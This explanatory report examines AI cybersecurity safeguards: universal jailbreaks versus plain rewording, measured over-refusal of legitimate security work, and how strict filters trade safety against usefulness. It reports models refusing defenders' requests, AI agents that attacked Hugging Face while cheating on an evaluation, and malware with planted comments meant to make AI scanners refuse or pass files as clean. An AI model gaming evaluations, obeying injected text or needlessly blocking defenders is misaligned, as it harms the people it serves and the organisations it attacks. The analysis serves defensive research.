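In an expert test of this kind, specialists look for the most effective attack available. If they try 500 methods and one works on every request, the safeguards fail the test, even if the other 499 never work. Finding out whether ordinary rewording works requires measuring the average success rate of people who describe their task in neutral terms and try a few times.

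How well a service resists universal jailbreaks does not predict how often it refuses reworded requests, or vice versa. A service could have a universal jailbreak that only specialists can find and still refuse most plainly reworded requests. Another could resist every universal jailbreak but often write malware components for people who ask calmly, if each wording works for only one or two requests. Many of the defenses in the system cards target reusable methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, describes thousands of hours of testing against universal jailbreaks. This priority is sensible because a reusable method can do the most damage, but it leaves one-off rewordings less thoroughly tested.

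The requests also differ. OpenAI gave the institute queries it already considered malicious, so every full answer was a failure. A reworded request for malware often asks for something the company's rules allow, such as a routine that encrypts files. When the chatbot supplies it, even to a criminal, the company does not count this as a safeguard failure or a jailbreak. The four companies that tested Astra could therefore find no qualifying jailbreak while an ordinary user assembled simple malware from permitted parts.

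Researchers could measure the effect of ordinary rewording by sending matched pairs of requests through the public service from new, unverified accounts. They would need to allow the same small number of attempts for each wording, let the account monitoring run for several weeks and check whether the resulting code worked. Some testers should have ordinary programming skills, because a specialist would probably rephrase a blocked request more effectively than a typical user.

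## What stricter filtering costs defenders

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Security work is especially prone to it because people who study attacks use the same vocabulary, and often the same code, as people who plan them. An analyst who asks a model how a piece of ransomware chooses files has to show it the routine that does this. The criminal who wrote the ransomware may have got that routine from a chatbot by asking for ordinary file-handling code.

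Criminals can avoid a filter more easily than security analysts can. A person writing new malware can describe it in any words, but an analyst works with existing evidence, such as a malicious program, a log of the attacker's commands or a ransom note. Rewriting that evidence in neutral terms would make the analysis worthless. A filter that reacts to wording can therefore block an analyst and let a careful criminal through, and tightening it may cause more new refusals for analysts than for criminals.

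### The first false refusal rates

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model declines because they look malicious. The paper compared each model's rate with how often it refused requests for help with attacks. Several models from early 2024 refused fewer than 15% of the harmless requests. CodeLlama-70B refused 70% of them but refused attack requests only about as often as other leading models, so its extra caution made it much less useful without making it clearly safer.

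On average, the models complied with 28% of the attack requests, down from 52% in the first version of the test a few months earlier. Bhatt and colleagues took this as a sign that the industry was paying more attention to the risk. However, the two averages cover partly different models, and the first version had no harmless requests, so these figures can't be used to tell whether false refusals rose as compliance fell.

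*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) illustrates why a test needs harmless prompts too. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of encoded harmful prompts, but it could have done so either because it recognized the harm or because it refused anything encoded.

### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), analyzed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the defenders' requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

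The table compares prompts that contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", with prompts in which students said they were authorized. The prompt counts are estimates calculated from the published rates.

| Type of prompt | Approximate number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an attack word | 118 | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack word | 2,272 | 11.2% |
| States authorization | 120 | 21.8% |
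| Doesn't state authorization | 2,270 | 11.6% |
| Contains an attack word and states authorization | 10 | 50.0% |
| Contains an attack word but doesn't state authorization | 108 | 28.7% |

Campbell and colleagues compared different requests sorted by vocabulary, as in RMCBench. The prompts with attack words may therefore have been riskier than those without, although the researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. The listed words also explain only a small part of the refusals, since they appeared in about 5% of the prompts and about seven out of eight refused prompts contained none of them.

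The researchers also trained programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorization scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused prompts that broadly resembled harmful ones, so defenders could not have avoided most refusals by leaving out a few words.

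Students who said they were authorized were refused more often, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. When the researchers removed these claims and kept the rest of each request, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than a comparison between different prompts. Some of the drop may still be chance, because the researchers don't report resending the original wording. The 50% rate in the table is weak evidence because it represents only about five refusals out of ten requests.

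The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". They call their refusal rates upper bounds because the search flagged 50% of a sample of 200 responses, while human readers judged only 35% to be refusals. But the search flagged just 12.2% of all responses, so flagged responses must have been overrepresented in the sample. The published agreement figures imply that the search wrongly flagged 35 responses in the sample and missed five real refusals. If the same error rates applied to the full set, the corrected refusal rate would be about 12.3%, almost the same as the uncorrected rate. That estimate depends heavily on the five missed refusals, so the true rate could be a few points higher or lower.

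The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis, the two highest rates. They refused no requests for log analysis. The users were students and the models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to professionals using current services.

### Ordinary programming tasks

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* reports that later tests adopted the idea of weighing safety against usefulness. Some of them, however, measure usefulness with ordinary programming tasks. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured it this way for a system that adds security instructions to a coding agent's system prompt. A language model writes the instructions from either known attacks or records of agents carrying out harmful requests. One set of instructions based on known attacks reduced the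 average severity of the malware that six models produced from 3.37 to 0.58 on a ten-point scale.

The researchers gave the models 731 ordinary software tasks. In 32 of 36 combinations of model and type of instructions, the model refused at most about five tasks (0.68%) on safety grounds. The four combinations with higher refusal rates all used instructions based on recorded failures. The worst single set of instructions made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks, compared with 0.27% for the corresponding instructions based on known attacks.

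Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how general the instructions are. Instructions based on known attacks usually name particular commands that ordinary tasks don't contain, while those based on failures describe broader warning signs that can also appear in honest requests. For example, a model following one of these broader instructions might treat a claim of administrator authorization as a trick.

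The low refusal rates are good news for most programmers but are little evidence of how often defenders would be refused, because these weren't security tasks. An analyst's logs are full of the commands and file paths that the more specific instructions tell a model to watch for. Instructions that almost never interfere with ordinary programming could therefore cause many refusals in an investigation. The test also measured only refusals, not whether the agents could still complete the work.

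### Current models

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on security work. For each of 430 vulnerable programs, they made three separate requests: find and explain a flaw, demonstrate that a known flaw is real, and turn a known flaw into an exploit. Three security experts rated how close each demonstration would bring an attacker to a working attack. The researchers counted the explanations and the less dangerous demonstrations as safe, which gave 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

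Five of the seven closed models, whose developers don't release their weights, refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two answered some risky requests and were poor at telling more dangerous demonstrations from less dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 76% of the more dangerous ones.

How much of this is over-refusal depends on which requests one considers safe. The five strict models refused all 157 of the less dangerous demonstrations, which make up 27% of the safe requests. A developer who considers any demonstration too risky for an unverified user wouldn't count these refusals as mistakes. The experts also disagreed in about 18% of comparisons between two experts' ratings, with one classing the demonstration as safe and the other as risky.

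Most of this dispute doesn't apply to the requests for explanations. Based on the published totals, GPT-6 Astra refused about 1% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol about 24% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 49%. All three refused every risky request, so the extra refusals by Sol and Opus 5.5 added no safety in this test. But each request stated openly whether it was for an explanation or an exploit. Astra's filters might separate the two less reliably if attackers disguised what they wanted.

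The providers' filters, including automatic switches to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, rather than the models themselves. Astra's filters usually stopped a request immediately, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before a refusal. In eight cases, it had already left a working demonstration or exploit in the user's folder. Such late refusals waste honest users' time and may not stop attackers.

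The researchers also added unverified claims about the user to 50 of the tasks. When the user claimed to be a student working on an assignment, Opus 5.5 answered 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%, and still refused all the risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra answered as many safe requests as before but refused 20.8% of risky ones, down from 54.5%. Three other models hardly changed.

These results come from a single run of each model and concern software flaws, not malware. Users with verified access would probably get far more help.

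The three open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check. An attacker blocked by a commercial service therefore has a capable alternative. A defender can use the same models, but must first find the hardware or a trustworthy provider to run them.

### A blocked investigation

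In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to switch away from leading commercial models while responding to an attack. An autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and stolen credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to use the commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

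The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The investigators used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company's systems.

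Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models, but a later article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its own models carried out the attack while trying to cheat on an evaluation. It confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

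The case shows that safeguards can block legitimate work during an emergency, but not how much harm this causes. Hugging Face doesn't report how many requests the safeguards blocked or how much time it lost before switching. It also had the equipment and expertise to run a large model, which a hospital or small business might not. The company advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Its business is built on sharing open models, so it benefits from this advice, but the advice is sensible for anyone whose investigation could stall. Defenders could also apply for verified access in advance, since an approval that takes days would come too late during an attack.

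Hugging Face added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Malware that tries to provoke a refusal

Hugging Face's evidence triggered the safeguards by accident, but attackers have begun trying to trigger them on purpose. The security company ESET found an example in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, reports that the attackers had added a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so the text had no effect on the malware. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to read the comment and refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

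The trick exploits how simple AI scanners work. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* explains that such a scanner tells the model to act as a malware analyst and then pastes in the suspicious file. Because the model receives its instructions and the attacker's text together, it may treat a sentence in the file as a request from the user.

There is no public evidence that the comment worked. ESET describes what the attackers were trying to do, but neither ESET nor *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) reports that any scanner stopped reading. The comment does suggest that the group expected its target to use AI.

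Other attackers have tried similar methods. WeLiveSecurity describes malicious software packages with false instructions telling an AI scanner to report them as clean, and another that repeats a phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the model's reading capacity. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) covers a case in which text at the start of a file could cause refusals or confusion in weak scanning systems. Conventional detection still works because programs that look for known patterns or suspicious behavior have no rules about forbidden topics. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that AI analysis needs support from several other kinds of detection.

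The danger also depends on what a scanner does after a refusal. The attacker succeeds if the scanner lets the file through, but if it sends the file to a person, the planted text draws attention to the malware. Human review helps only while refusals are rare. If a model refuses a third of legitimate malware analysis, as the older models did in the student competition, the scanner would send so many files for review that a refusal caused by an attacker could go unnoticed.

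### Which false refusals are worth bearing

People who favor strict filters can accept all these measurements and still argue that the refusals are justified. Most false refusals delay an honest user by a few minutes, while a serious attack can close a hospital. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) lend some support to this argument in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They point out that a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm, so preventing one of those attacks could outweigh many delays. But they also note that the benefit to defenders is easy to underestimate because it accumulates over many ordinary requests.

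The comparison can be written as a condition. Suppose a stricter filter blocks M more malicious requests and B more legitimate ones. It is worthwhile if

M × s × H > B × c

where s is the share of the blocked malicious requests whose senders can't get equivalent help elsewhere, H is the average harm that blocking one of those requests prevents and c is the average cost of a false refusal. B will usually be much larger than M, because malicious requests are rare.

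Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stricter filter blocks 10 more malicious requests and 10,000 more legitimate ones, and that each false refusal costs $15 of someone's time. The false refusals then cost $150,000 in total. If none of the attackers has an alternative, the filter prevents more harm than it costs when each blocked malicious request would have led to more than $15,000 of harm on average. If nine out of ten attackers can switch to another model, that average must exceed $150,000.

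Nobody has published all the numbers needed to make this estimate for a real service. The studies above give false refusal rates for test prompts and a student competition, not for professionals at work. A company could estimate B by having independent experts review a random sample of blocked requests. It could also count the users who, after a refusal, passed verification and got help with the same task. To estimate c, it would need to record how long each refusal delayed the work, with separate figures for emergencies, because a few long delays during attacks could do more harm than thousands of minor interruptions.

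The value of s is the hardest to find, because a company can't see what blocked users do on other services. Even a low false refusal rate would be hard to justify for routine malware, where s may be close to zero, but the same rate might be acceptable for stopping an attack that only the newest commercial models can carry out.

Linder and colleagues propose setting refusal policies in a similar way. They would rate each kind of request by how much of an attack the answer performs, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it requires, how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. The ratings rely on expert judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that rating requests one at a time can't deal with tasks split across several requests. Even so, a developer using the method would have to state how much defensive work it is willing to block to stop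 each kind of attack.
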